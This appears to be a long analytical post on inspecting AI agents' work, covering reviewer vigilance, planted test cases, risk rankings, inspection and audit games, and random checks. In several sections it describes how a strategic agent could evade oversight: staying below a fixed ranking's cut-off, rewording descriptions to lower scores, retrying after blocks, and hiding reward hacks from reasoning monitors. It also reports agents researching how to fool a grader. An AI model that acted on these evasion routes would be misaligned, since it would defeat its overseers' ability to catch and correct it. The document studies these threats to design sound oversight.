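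Reviewers are also better at recognizing harm when it is more common in what they read. If a filter blocks the obvious attacks and passes everything else to a person, harm becomes rarer in what that person reads, and they become more likely to miss the attacks that remain. Sawyer and Hancock call this effect of better automation the "prevalence paradox". A gate that clears harmless items and passes on suspicious ones makes harm more common in what the person reads. In the invented chain of checks, only 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, but 77 of the 177 that reached the person were. A good ranking could therefore bring reviewers more harmful items and make them more likely to recognize each one. The improvement in recognition may be small if harm in what they review stays as rare as incidents were among Meta's riskiest diffs.

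### Fewer decisions, with more in each

A team can ask reviewers to make fewer decisions, with more context for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the user all of it. In the tax example, the developer would approve a plan at the start and, at the end, read one set of edits and a list of everything the agent had opened outside the project. The file of production passwords would be easier to notice in that list than in the fortieth prompt.

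Irreversible actions, such as looking up customers' orders, would still need approval before they run. If those were the only prompts left, a session might have three instead of 60, and the user would never reach the point where Anthropic's testers stopped only 5%.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Automatically comparing the agent's actions with the approved plan would make that assumption less risky.

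### Planting test cases

A team can estimate d, the chance that an inspection catches the harm, by planting cases whose answers it already knows. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes how airports measure each screener's detection rate by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. For agents, a team could copy a real transcript, insert a harmful action and put the copy in the normal queue. The team should tell the reviewer that the case was planted as soon as they report the problem, before anyone shuts down a working agent. Evans and colleagues similarly revealed a planted case only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

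The team also needs to plant harmless cases, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every harmful one. It needs a fair number of both, because a catch rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. The radiologists caught 35 of 50 cancers, which is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 81%.

Planting more harmful cases measures reviewers' catch rate sooner, but it would probably also make reviewers more alert, so the measured rate would be higher than in a queue without planted cases. Suppose a team reads 200 transcripts a week and one in 600 is harmful. Planting two harmful cases a week would raise the share of harmful transcripts from 0.17% to about 1.2%, and collecting 50 results would take 25 weeks. Planting ten a week would shorten that to five weeks but raise the share to about 5%.

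A team may want that extra alertness, especially since other ways of achieving it have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

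In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were the same letter, and detection of that letter in the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. False alarms hardly changed in any of the experiments. A team that plants only leaked passwords should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing deleted backups, and it will not learn how many of those they miss.

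Model inspectors need planted cases too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding transcripts to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic could not access. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Without the second set, Anthropic could not have known whether the classifier had improved in general or only on the attacks used to tune it.

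Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss a planted case. They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but warn that employers could misuse this data to judge staff. Review time may also be a poor guide to attention. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, when people's minds had wandered, they took longer to decide that no target was there.

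### False alarms early in the queue

When a ranking puts many false alarms first, the reviewer starts with a long run of harmless items and is likely to become bored and reluctant to object. In the invented example of a million actions, one in 49 of the classifier's flags was correct, so a reviewer would have a 36% chance of finding nothing harmful in the first 50 flags. If one in ten were correct, that chance would be about 0.5%.

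Reviewers can therefore stop more harmful actions with a shorter queue. Suppose 200 flagged actions include ten harmful ones, and the ranking puts eight of them in the first 100. A reviewer who reads all 200 and catches 60% of the harmful actions stops six on average. One who reads only the first 100 and stays alert enough to catch 80% stops 6.4 on average, in half the time. The reviewer stops more with the shorter queue as long as they catch more than 75% of the harmful actions in it, and a model can check the other 100 flags.

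Planted cases would show whether reviewers reach that 75% and how long they sustain it. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. If a team records where each planted case falls in the queue, it can see when reviewers start to miss more and set its own limit there.

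## When the agent knows the ranking

A ranking built from past data works only if new harmful actions resemble past ones. Whether they do depends on why an agent misbehaves.

Some agents make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder after misreading a path. These mistakes don't depend on inspection, so a ranking can find them the way it finds bugs. In other agents, training has weakened a signal that the ranking relies on, although the agent isn't trying to hide anything. A strategic agent adapts its actions to the inspections. There is already some sign of this. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 researched ways to fool its automated grader.

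### A signal that training has weakened

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

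If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have found about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. The number it found would have fallen by about a tenth while the number of hacks rose by about a quarter.

The model lost reward for taking a shortcut only when it wrote about the shortcut, so training favoured silence even if the model planned none of this. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

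Losing this signal would make reward hacking harder to catch. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, found that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one limited to actions and outputs. A company that penalised its agents for high risk scores would probably make the scores less reliable in the same way, because the agents would have an incentive to lower them, as engineers at Meta had to get their diffs below the threshold. The best protection is to keep whatever the risk model uses out of the training reward.

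### What a fixed list leaves uninspected

A team that reads only the 50 highest-ranked of 1,000 transcripts never sees the other 950, so a strategic agent that knows the ranking can do harm without any risk of inspection by staying out of the top 50. Suppose the top 50 used to contain 60% of harmful sessions, which is an excellent result. If the agent can predict its scores and keep them low enough, the team will find none of its harmful sessions, whereas 50 transcripts chosen at random would still include 5% of them on average. An AUC measured on past data would not reflect this drop.

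*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) makes the same objection to any fixed order for investigating security alerts, because a determined attacker can choose attacks that analysts rarely look into.

A fixed list still has some value against such an agent. If certain harms require actions that score high, the list rules them out and leaves the agent only other harms. The cut-off also moves with the day's traffic. If it can fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, the agent has to stay below 0.35 to be sure of avoiding inspection.

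Keeping the ranking secret would help for a while, but details of a classifier may leak, and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015, *Strategic Classification*). An agent receives many such decisions, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Anthropic's auto mode also gives the agent the reason for each block. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) borrows a principle from cryptography and argues that an audit scheme should still be effective when everyone knows how it works.

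### Features an agent can change

Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor, but parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Some features are much harder to fake. A spammer could make a message look innocent by removing its link to malware, but the message would then have no purpose.

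The features in a risk score for agents differ in the same way.

| Feature | Who controls it | What it costs the agent to look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a description | Agent | A few tokens |
| Size of a code change | Mostly the agent | Some extra steps |
| Number of files touched | Partly the agent | Depends on the task |
| Whether a file belongs to a critical service | Team | Giving up on that file |
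| Permissions an action needs | Team | Giving up whatever the permission allows |
| Earlier incidents with the same file | Nobody, once they have happened | Giving up on that file |

Written reasoning may also belong in the first row, at least for some models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

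An agent can sometimes get around even the signals in the lower rows. It can't make a payment file less critical, but it can look for another file that serves the same purpose. Criticality and permissions are therefore most reliable when the harm depends on one particular resource, such as the only database that holds customers' orders.

Dropping every feature that the agent controls would be a mistake, because size and wording still help find honest errors. Strategic classification is a way to keep such features while accounting for some gaming. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees it and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if not. Moving from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2 to him, so he will change his features to get accepted if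 the cost is less than 2. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original features.

Jury's best response is to make the cut-off stricter by about as much as Contestant can shift the score. Suppose harmless actions score at most 0.3 and harmful ones at least 0.6, and an agent can lower a score by up to 0.2 before the effort outweighs the benefit. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent can lower a harmful action's score from 0.65 to 0.45 and avoid being flagged. A cut-off of 0.35 flags every harmful action, because none can score below 0.4, and it still flags no harmless ones. If some harmless actions scored 0.4, however, the stricter cut-off would flag them unless the agent made the effort to lower their scores too.

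Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier when the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

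Applying this to agents requires estimating how much effort an agent needs to change each feature. That effort may be close to zero for anything the agent writes, since a model can almost effortlessly reword a description that would take a person several minutes. If changing a feature takes no effort, a strategic agent can get around any cut-off on it.

Randomness helps in some of the remaining cases. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proposes drawing the classifier at random from a set. In its experiments, a mixture of two decision trees did better than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. The mixture kept its advantage when the people being classified pooled their observations, whereas methods that conceal one fixed classifier lost theirs. Copies of the same model could also pool their observations, for example through shared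 files.

### The inspection game

The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, gives the rate of inspection at which misbehaviour stops being worthwhile. It uses four quantities:

- g, what the agent gains if it misbehaves and nobody catches it
- L, what it loses if an inspector catches it
- q, the probability that a team inspects the action
- d, the chance that an inspection catches the problem

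An inspector catches the agent with probability q × d. In that case the agent loses L and gets nothing from misbehaving. Otherwise it gains g. If good behaviour is worth 0, the expected value of misbehaving is:

(1 − qd) × g − qd × L

This is zero or less when qd × (g + L) is at least g. Misbehaviour therefore stops paying when:

q ≥ g / (d × (g + L))

The table gives the required inspection rate for a gain of 1. Two of the detection chances come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

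| Inspector | d | Required q if L = 9 | Required q if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 0.136 | 0.74 | Impossible |
| Invented inspector | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

A team that relied on reviewers like the testers would have to inspect 74% of actions, compared with 11% for a team that used the classifier. When the required q is above 1, inspecting every action would not be enough.

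The formula assumes that an agent loses its gain, g, when an inspector catches it. If the inspection comes too late to undo anything, the agent keeps g and the required rate becomes g / (d × L). With d at 0.5, this raises the required rate only from 0.20 to 0.22 when L is 9, but doubles it when L is 1.

If a policy deters all misbehaviour, inspectors never find any. Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000, and an inspection costs $10 and prevents the harm half the time. An inspection then saves money only if the chance of misbehaviour is above 2%. A manager who sees months of clean results may therefore cut the inspections, which removes the deterrent.

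With g at 1 and L at 9, if neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the stable outcome is for the team to inspect 20% of actions and the agent to misbehave in 2% of them. This costs the team an average of $20 per action, $2 for inspections and $18 for harm from misbehavior it misses. If the team instead commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of actions, whatever it finds, it pays only about $2 per action, because a rational agent then never misbehaves.

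### Several temptations and one budget

Most teams have to divide their inspections among several kinds of action. In the invented example below, each day an agent takes 100 actions of each kind, L is 9, and d is 0.5.

| Kind of action | Past fault rate | Agent's gain | Required q | Inspections a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing test code | 5% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Changing production settings | 2% | 1 | 0.20 | 20 |
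| Opening customer records | 0.1% | 6 | 0.80 | 80 |

About 104 inspections a day would remove the incentive to misbehave in any of the three. If the same 104 inspections were assigned by past fault rate, they would cover all the test edits and four of the settings changes, so the agent could misuse customer records with no risk of inspection.

Ranking agents' work by harm prevented per unit of cost assumes that p, the probability of harm, is fixed for each item. For a strategic agent, p depends on how often the team inspects. Customer records may have a low fault rate only because people used to watch them closely, so moving inspections elsewhere could raise that rate. Coverage should therefore depend on what the agent could gain.

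With half the budget, 52 inspections, the team can't deter everything, but it can make the agent's best option as unattractive as possible. To leave the agent an expected payoff of u from one kind of action, the team should inspect that kind with probability:

q = (g − u) / (d × (g + L))

Here, all 52 inspections should go to customer records. The agent's expected payoff from misusing them falls from 6 to 2.1. The other two kinds get no inspections, but their payoffs are only 1 and 0.2, so the agent has no reason to switch to them. Better inspectors would help more than any reallocation. If d were 0.89, about 59 inspections would deter misbehaviour of all three kinds.

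Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use essentially the same formula for people who make false claims to get money, such as welfare applicants who understate their savings. They assume that an audit always detects a false claim, and their penalty includes both g and L. In one of their real examples, a driver in Virginia who evades a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, checking 5/105 of drivers, just under 5%, would make evasion pointless.

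At exactly that rate, a person gains as much from honesty as from evasion. Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the auditor, so the auditor needs to inspect slightly more often than the formula gives. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the day's claims is no better than fixing them in advance, which suits a team that wants to publish its rates and keep to them.

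It is harder to know what an agent would gain from an action. An agent that has learned only to pass its tests would gain a lot by altering the tests and nothing by reading customer records. A team that doesn't know what the agent is after can assume that the agent's gain from each action equals the harm the action would do. This protects against the worst case, but it may leave too few inspections for the actions the agent is inclined to take.

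### Security games, audit games and alert queues

Researchers have modeled this kind of problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. In a security game, the defender has too few patrols to protect every target, so it publishes the probability of a patrol at each one and draws the schedule at random. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists airport security, coast guard patrols and poaching prevention among the applications.

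In audit games, the defender also chooses the punishment. Blocki and colleagues use the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. A harsher punishment reduces the number of audits needed, but it has drawbacks, such as a fearful workplace.

Suppose the hospital can audit only one of two records. An employee gains 3 from misusing the first or 1 from misusing the second, but nothing if the hospital audits that record. Without a fine, the hospital does best to audit the first record 75% of the time and the second 25%, which leaves the employee an expected gain of 0.75 from misusing either. If an employee who is caught also pays a fine of 1, the best split is 67% and 33%, and the expected gain falls to 0.33.

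With more targets, Blocki and colleagues solve a separate problem for each one, assuming that target is the employee's best choice, and keep the solution that is best for the hospital. The usual linear methods don't work because the audit probabilities are multiplied by the punishment, but their algorithm can get as close to the best solution as the user wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets. A team with a database specialist and a model that reviews code would face this version of the problem.

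Alert queues resemble agent oversight more closely, because most of what reaches the inspector is harmless. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff access patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and trigger more than 30,000 alerts. Yan and colleagues sorted alerts into types, such as an employee opening the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same surname. Their method randomly chooses an order for inspecting the types, using calculated probabilities, and limits how much of the budget each type can use.

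They compared it with several simpler policies on 28 days of the hospital's logs. In one, a fixed ranking, the auditor checks as many alerts as possible of the type most valuable to an attacker before moving to the next type. This tended to do very poorly, even compared with a random order, because attackers could predict it. The calculated policy did much better than all the alternatives. With a budget of 90 inspections, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, it deterred every attacker. The results on 1,000 credit card applications were similar.

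However, these attackers were simulated. Yan and colleagues made up their gains and penalties, and assumed that all of them knew the policy and chose the best response. The comparison therefore shows that a predictable order fails against perfectly rational attackers, which the theory already implies, but not that the hospital's employees would behave this way. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be less rational, and say they don't know how sensitive the results are to the parameters.

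Tong and colleagues give the attacker even more information. It knows which alerts are waiting, which ones analysts have already investigated and the probabilities in the defender's policy, but not the outcome of the next draw. One learning program searches for the best attack on the current mix of defences, and another searches for the best defence against the current mix of attacks. The system adds the new attack and defence to its collection, recalculates the two mixes and repeats until neither side can improve much. This took fewer than 15 rounds. In tests on network intrusions and fraud, the resulting policy was significantly more effective than the alternatives.

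Two details of that work would carry over to agents. The defender can make the random draw after all the day's alerts have come in, so an attacker cannot find out the result in advance. And if harmless activity almost never triggers a certain type of alert, the defender should inspect every alert of that type. For agents, this might include alerts for attempts to send a file of passwords to an outside address.

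### Whether inspection deters people

Field experiments offer a better test of deterrence than simulations. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that their chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Independent engineers later estimated what each road should have cost. By this measure, about 28% of reported spending was missing in villages that did not expect an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that did.

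Even certain inspection therefore reduced the missing money by less than a third. In the inspection game, q was 1, so either the auditors were bad at detecting theft or the officials expected little punishment. Olken also found that project officials gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. Some officials had apparently switched to a kind of corruption that the audits discouraged less. A strategic agent might do the same when a team inspects only one kind of harm.

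In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to some people in both groups, warning that an audit was possible or certain. Both the audits and the letters significantly increased self-reported income. Neither changed how people reported income that the authority already knew about from employers or banks, because people hardly ever misreported it.

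That difference is probably the most useful result for agent oversight. Most Danish taxpayers were honest about their wages because a false figure would not have matched the employer's report. A system's log of tool calls is like the employer's report, and an agent's description of its work is like self-declared income. A team may gain more by automatically checking the description against the log than by threatening to inspect the description more often.

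Both experiments support the basic prediction that a higher chance of inspection reduces misbehaviour. But the subjects were people who had money and reputations to lose and had been told about the audits.

### Whether a loss means anything to an agent

A team can block an agent's action, end the session, remove the agent's permissions, or retrain or withdraw the model. It is unclear whether an agent treats any of these as a loss the way a person treats a fine.

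L has a definite meaning during training, because a penalty changes the model's future behaviour. Even with the right incentive, though, the model may not learn the intended behaviour. Casheekar and Tangirala studied teams of simple simulated agents that earn a shared reward for completed tasks, including unsafe ones. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, and an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that fail to report.

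In one of their examples, four agents witness each task, the tasks are worth 1 in total and the expected fines for complete silence are 1.5. Silence earns −0.5 and reporting earns 0, but training changes behaviour in small steps. If all four agents, acting independently, reduce their probability of silence from 100% to 99%, the chance that a task goes ahead falls to 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. The team loses about 0.039 in rewards and saves only 0.015 in fines. Training therefore pushes the agents back towards silence, even though they would all be better off reporting.

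In the experiments, none of 48 teams with a fully shared network recovered from silence when their members acted independently, but all 48 recovered with the same audit budget when the members made a single shared choice. These were small networks in a simple game, so the results are only weak evidence about language models. But they show that a team can satisfy the deterrence formula and still fail to change an agent that learns by trial and error.

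After training, a block or a fine no longer changes the model directly. It can affect later behaviour only if the agent remembers it, the developer uses it in further training, or the model has learned to anticipate such consequences. For a model that anticipates them, L could be large, because one discovery might lead the developer to retrain or withdraw every copy, or small if the developer will replace the model in a few months anyway.

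If L is zero, the required inspection rate becomes 1/d, which is above 1 for any inspector who ever misses anything. The agent then expects to gain from misbehaviour even if every action is inspected, so the team has to rely on detecting and preventing harm. Unpredictable inspection is still useful, because an agent that loses nothing when an inspector stops it still does better with actions that nobody inspects. If the inspection list were fixed, the agent would choose actions ranked below the cut-off.

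The team can also prevent harm by reducing what the agent could gain from it. If the agent in the earlier example has no access to customer records, its largest possible gain falls from 6 to 1, regardless of how it responds to penalties. If it needs the records for its work, the team could inspect each request before it runs. That would stop half of the harmful requests if d is 0.5, and 89% if d is 0.89.

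But an agent that faces no penalty for being blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 30% after three attempts and 69% after ten. Ending the session at the first block would keep the chance at 11%, but it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of being ended by mistake. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row is a compromise between these two risks.

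## Random checks beside the ranking

A team that inspects only the work with the highest risk scores learns nothing about the rest. Inspections supply the training labels, so the next risk model has the same gap. A strategic agent that has found a way to score low can therefore keep scoring low after every retraining, and so can an honest agent that keeps making a mistake the model doesn't detect.

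### Labels only for what someone inspected

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would skip the hearing only by releasing them. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients they suspect are ill, so estimates of how well a cheaper test works come from an unrepresentative group.

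Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a day, of which 100 use a new tool and two of those are harmful. The risk model gives all 100 low scores, so none is among the 50 changes that the team inspects each day. After 30 days the team has 1,500 labels, none for the new tool, and has let 60 harmful changes through. When the team retrains the model, it will have 3,000 examples of the tool being safe if uninspected changes are counted as harmless, and no examples of the tool if they are left out. Precision on the inspected changes may be high throughout.

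This is less of a problem for ordinary defect prediction, because many bugs come to light even when no reviewer looks for them, while agents' misbehaviour often goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it.

In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) call situations that an agent will often meet but that past logs hardly cover "audit blind spots". Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, so they fill these gaps with targeted trials, using a measure of how badly the data match the agent's future work. To calculate it, they square each kind of situation's share of that work, divide by its share of the data, and add up the results. The total is 1 when the data match the work perfectly.

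For example, suppose an agent will spend 90% of its time editing files and 10% querying a database, but file edits make up 99% of the logs. The mismatch is 0.81/0.99 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.82. If added database trials make up a tenth of the combined data, the mismatch falls to almost exactly 1. In two simulated environments and a test with real driving logs, the method estimated performance more accurately than using the logs alone. But it requires knowing what the agent's future work will look like, whereas random checks can find problems nobody expected.

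### Fifty inspections, split two ways

Suppose the team uses 30 of its 50 daily inspections on the highest-scoring changes and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 970. Each of those 970 changes now has a 2.1% chance (20/970) of being inspected.

If the 970 contain one violation, inspectors who never miss anything have a 2.1% chance of catching it. If an agent commits 50 violations in separate changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 20/970)^50, or 65%. The table also shows the chances when inspections catch only half of the violations they cover (d = 0.5).

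| Low-scored violations | Chance of catching at least one, d = 1 | Chance of catching at least one, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% |
| 50 | 65% | 40% |
| 150 | 96% | 79% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 96% |

Catching one violation can expose many others, because the team then knows what to search for in its logs. Random checks therefore suit repeated misconduct, as long as it is spread across changes. If the agent put all 50 violations into one change, the chance of inspecting that change would still be only 2.1%.

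Random checks do little against a single catastrophic act. Doubling the random share would raise the chance of catching it to 4%, and a 95% chance would require inspecting about 920 of the 970 changes with inspectors who never miss anything. Even then, an inspection after the event would come too late. The team has to block such an act in advance, for example by removing the permission it needs, or inspect every potentially catastrophic action before it runs. Random checks are also unlikely to deter the act. By the inspection game formula, a 2.1% inspection rate with d at 0.5 deters only an agent that would lose almost 100 times as much if caught as it stands to gain.

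The team also catches fewer harmful changes when it makes some of its checks random. If 2% of the changes ranked 31st to 50th are harmful, inspecting those 20 would catch an average of 0.4 harmful changes a day. If 0.1% of the other changes are harmful, 20 random checks a day would catch about one every 50 days. The random checks are therefore useful mainly for what they reveal about the work that nobody otherwise inspects.

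### Estimating what the ranking misses

Because the team knows each change's chance of inspection, it can estimate the total number of violations, including those it never saw. It does this with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each violation found as 1 divided by its chance of inspection. A violation in the top 30 counts once, because inspection was certain. One from the random share counts 970/20 = 48.5 times, because the 20 changes drawn represent all 970 outside the top 30.

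Suppose that in ten days the 300 ranked inspections find 24 violations and the 200 random ones find 2. The estimated total is:

24 × 1 + 2 × 48.5 = 121 violations in 10,000 changes, or 1.2%

Without weights, 26 violations in 500 inspections would give an estimated violation rate of 5.2%. The survey statistician Sharon Lohr warns in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* that leaving out the weights can badly bias estimates from samples drawn with unequal probabilities.

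The team can also use these figures to estimate the ranking's recall, which it could not have learned from the ranked inspections alone. The ranking put 24 of about 121 violations in the top 30, a recall of about 20%. This estimate is very rough because 97 of the 121 violations are extrapolated from two findings. The true total could plausibly be between about 36 and 370, which gives a recall of 6% to 67%. If inspectors catch only half of the violations in both shares, correcting for this doubles the estimated total but leaves the estimated recall at 20%.

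The weights can also be used in retraining. If each randomly inspected change counts 48.5 times, the training data resemble a whole day's work instead of the reviewers' queue.

Weighting works only if every change has some chance of inspection and the team knows that chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who have information that the records lack, such as a judge who has seen the defendant in court. Without further assumptions, the data may then give only a range of answers. A reviewer who picks transcripts on a hunch should therefore log them separately from the random draw. Unfinished reviews cause a similar bias if reviewers start with the highest scores and run out of time.

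*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. To get within 20% of the true share, a sample needs about 100 violating videos, but for the rarer violations a uniform random sample often contains none. If agents caused harm at the rate of incidents in Meta's test (0.17%), finding 100 cases would take about 59,000 random checks, or eight years at 20 a day.

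YouTube therefore samples videos with high classifier scores more heavily and corrects for this with weights. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the violation rate at each score gives the most precise estimate. Suppose 4% of the changes in a group of 100 are harmful, compared with 0.04% in a group of 900. A change in the first group is 100 times as likely to be harmful, so the team should sample it at ten times the rate. Of 50 inspections, about 26 would go to the first group and 24 to the second, whereas uniform sampling would split them 5 and 45.

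These rates come from past data, and uploaders may learn to make videos that the classifier scores low. Liu guards against this by drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample regardless of score. With a 10% share, a finding counts at most ten times as much as it would in a uniform sample, so one unexpected finding among the low-scoring videos cannot dominate the estimate.

### When random checks find nothing

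By the rule of three, if n random checks find no violations, the true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if 1% of changes contained violations, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely.

The rule assumes that inspectors catch every violation they examine. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so 300 clean checks with d at 0.5 show only that the rate is below about 2%.

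A team doing 20 random checks a day would reach 300 in 15 days. Finding no violations in those checks would still be compatible with almost ten violations a day among the 970 changes, or 19 if inspectors miss half of them. Lowering the limit to 0.17% would take 88 days with perfect inspectors and 176 with inspectors who miss half. The agent might have a new underlying model by then, and the team would have to restart the count, because checks can go out of date just as risk models do.

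### The square-root rule

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, derived another square-root rule, this one for finding a single wrongdoer in a population whose members pass checkpoints repeatedly. A company that runs the same agents every day has a similar problem if one of them keeps misbehaving.

Suppose agent i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and each check selects it with probability qᵢ. If it is the offender, the search takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the overall average is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ. A small increase in qᵢ shortens the average search in proportion to pᵢ/qᵢ². At the best allocation this ratio is the same for every agent, since otherwise the team could shorten the search by moving checks from one agent to another. The chance of selecting an agent should therefore be proportional to the square root of its risk, so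 an agent with nine times the risk of another gets three times the checks.

In an invented example, one of 100 agents is the offender. Ten of them are each nine times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 90, so the offender is equally likely to be in either group. The table gives the average number of checks needed to find the offender.

| How the team chooses | Offender among the 10 | Offender among the 90 | Overall |
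|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| By the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Down a ranked list, without repeats | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

Checking agents in proportion to their risk does no better than ignoring risk, because it keeps returning to the same innocent agents. Working down a ranked list does best by far, but the square-root rule is for searches that cannot use one. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) sets out the rule's assumptions: there is exactly one offender, the probabilities are known and constant, inspectors cannot work down a list, and they may select someone they have already cleared.

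A team supervising agents usually has both a ranked list and a record of past checks. The square-root rule is more relevant when one clean check is weak evidence of good behavior, perhaps because the agent misbehaves only occasionally. Even a search down the list must then check the same agents many times, and Press found that this narrows the gap between the two methods.

When inspections can fail, the best inspection rate is proportional to the square root of p/d. If inspectors catch only a quarter of one kind of problem (d = 0.25), the team should check for it twice as often as it would if they caught every case. Under the rule for ranking a day's work, a low d should instead move an item down the list. The rules differ because a fixed budget should go where each inspection prevents the most harm, while a search that continues until it succeeds needs extra checks where inspections often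 fail.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that average search length is the wrong measure when the offender needs to succeed only once. In his example, exactly one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and airport staff can search 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and the other 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The first row of the table gives Meng's results for a single flight, and the other rows apply his formula to an offender who passes through repeatedly.

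| Times the offender passes through | Escapes if staff search the top 220 | Escapes under the square-root rule | Escapes under uniform checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Searching the top-ranked passengers is best for one attempt, but it never improves with repetition because staff search the same 220 people every time. Uniform checks start badly but eventually beat the square-root rule. These figures assume that the risk estimates are right and that the offender does not react to them.

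### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined targeted and random inspection. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the two programmes. Operational audits target people who probably owe more tax. Research audits check nearly every line of the return for a random sample of people, drawn separately within groups based on income and tax credits. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate how much tax goes unreported and to train a score that helps select returns for operational audits. It doesn't train the score on the operational audits, which avoids the feedback problem but also means that their results can't improve the score.

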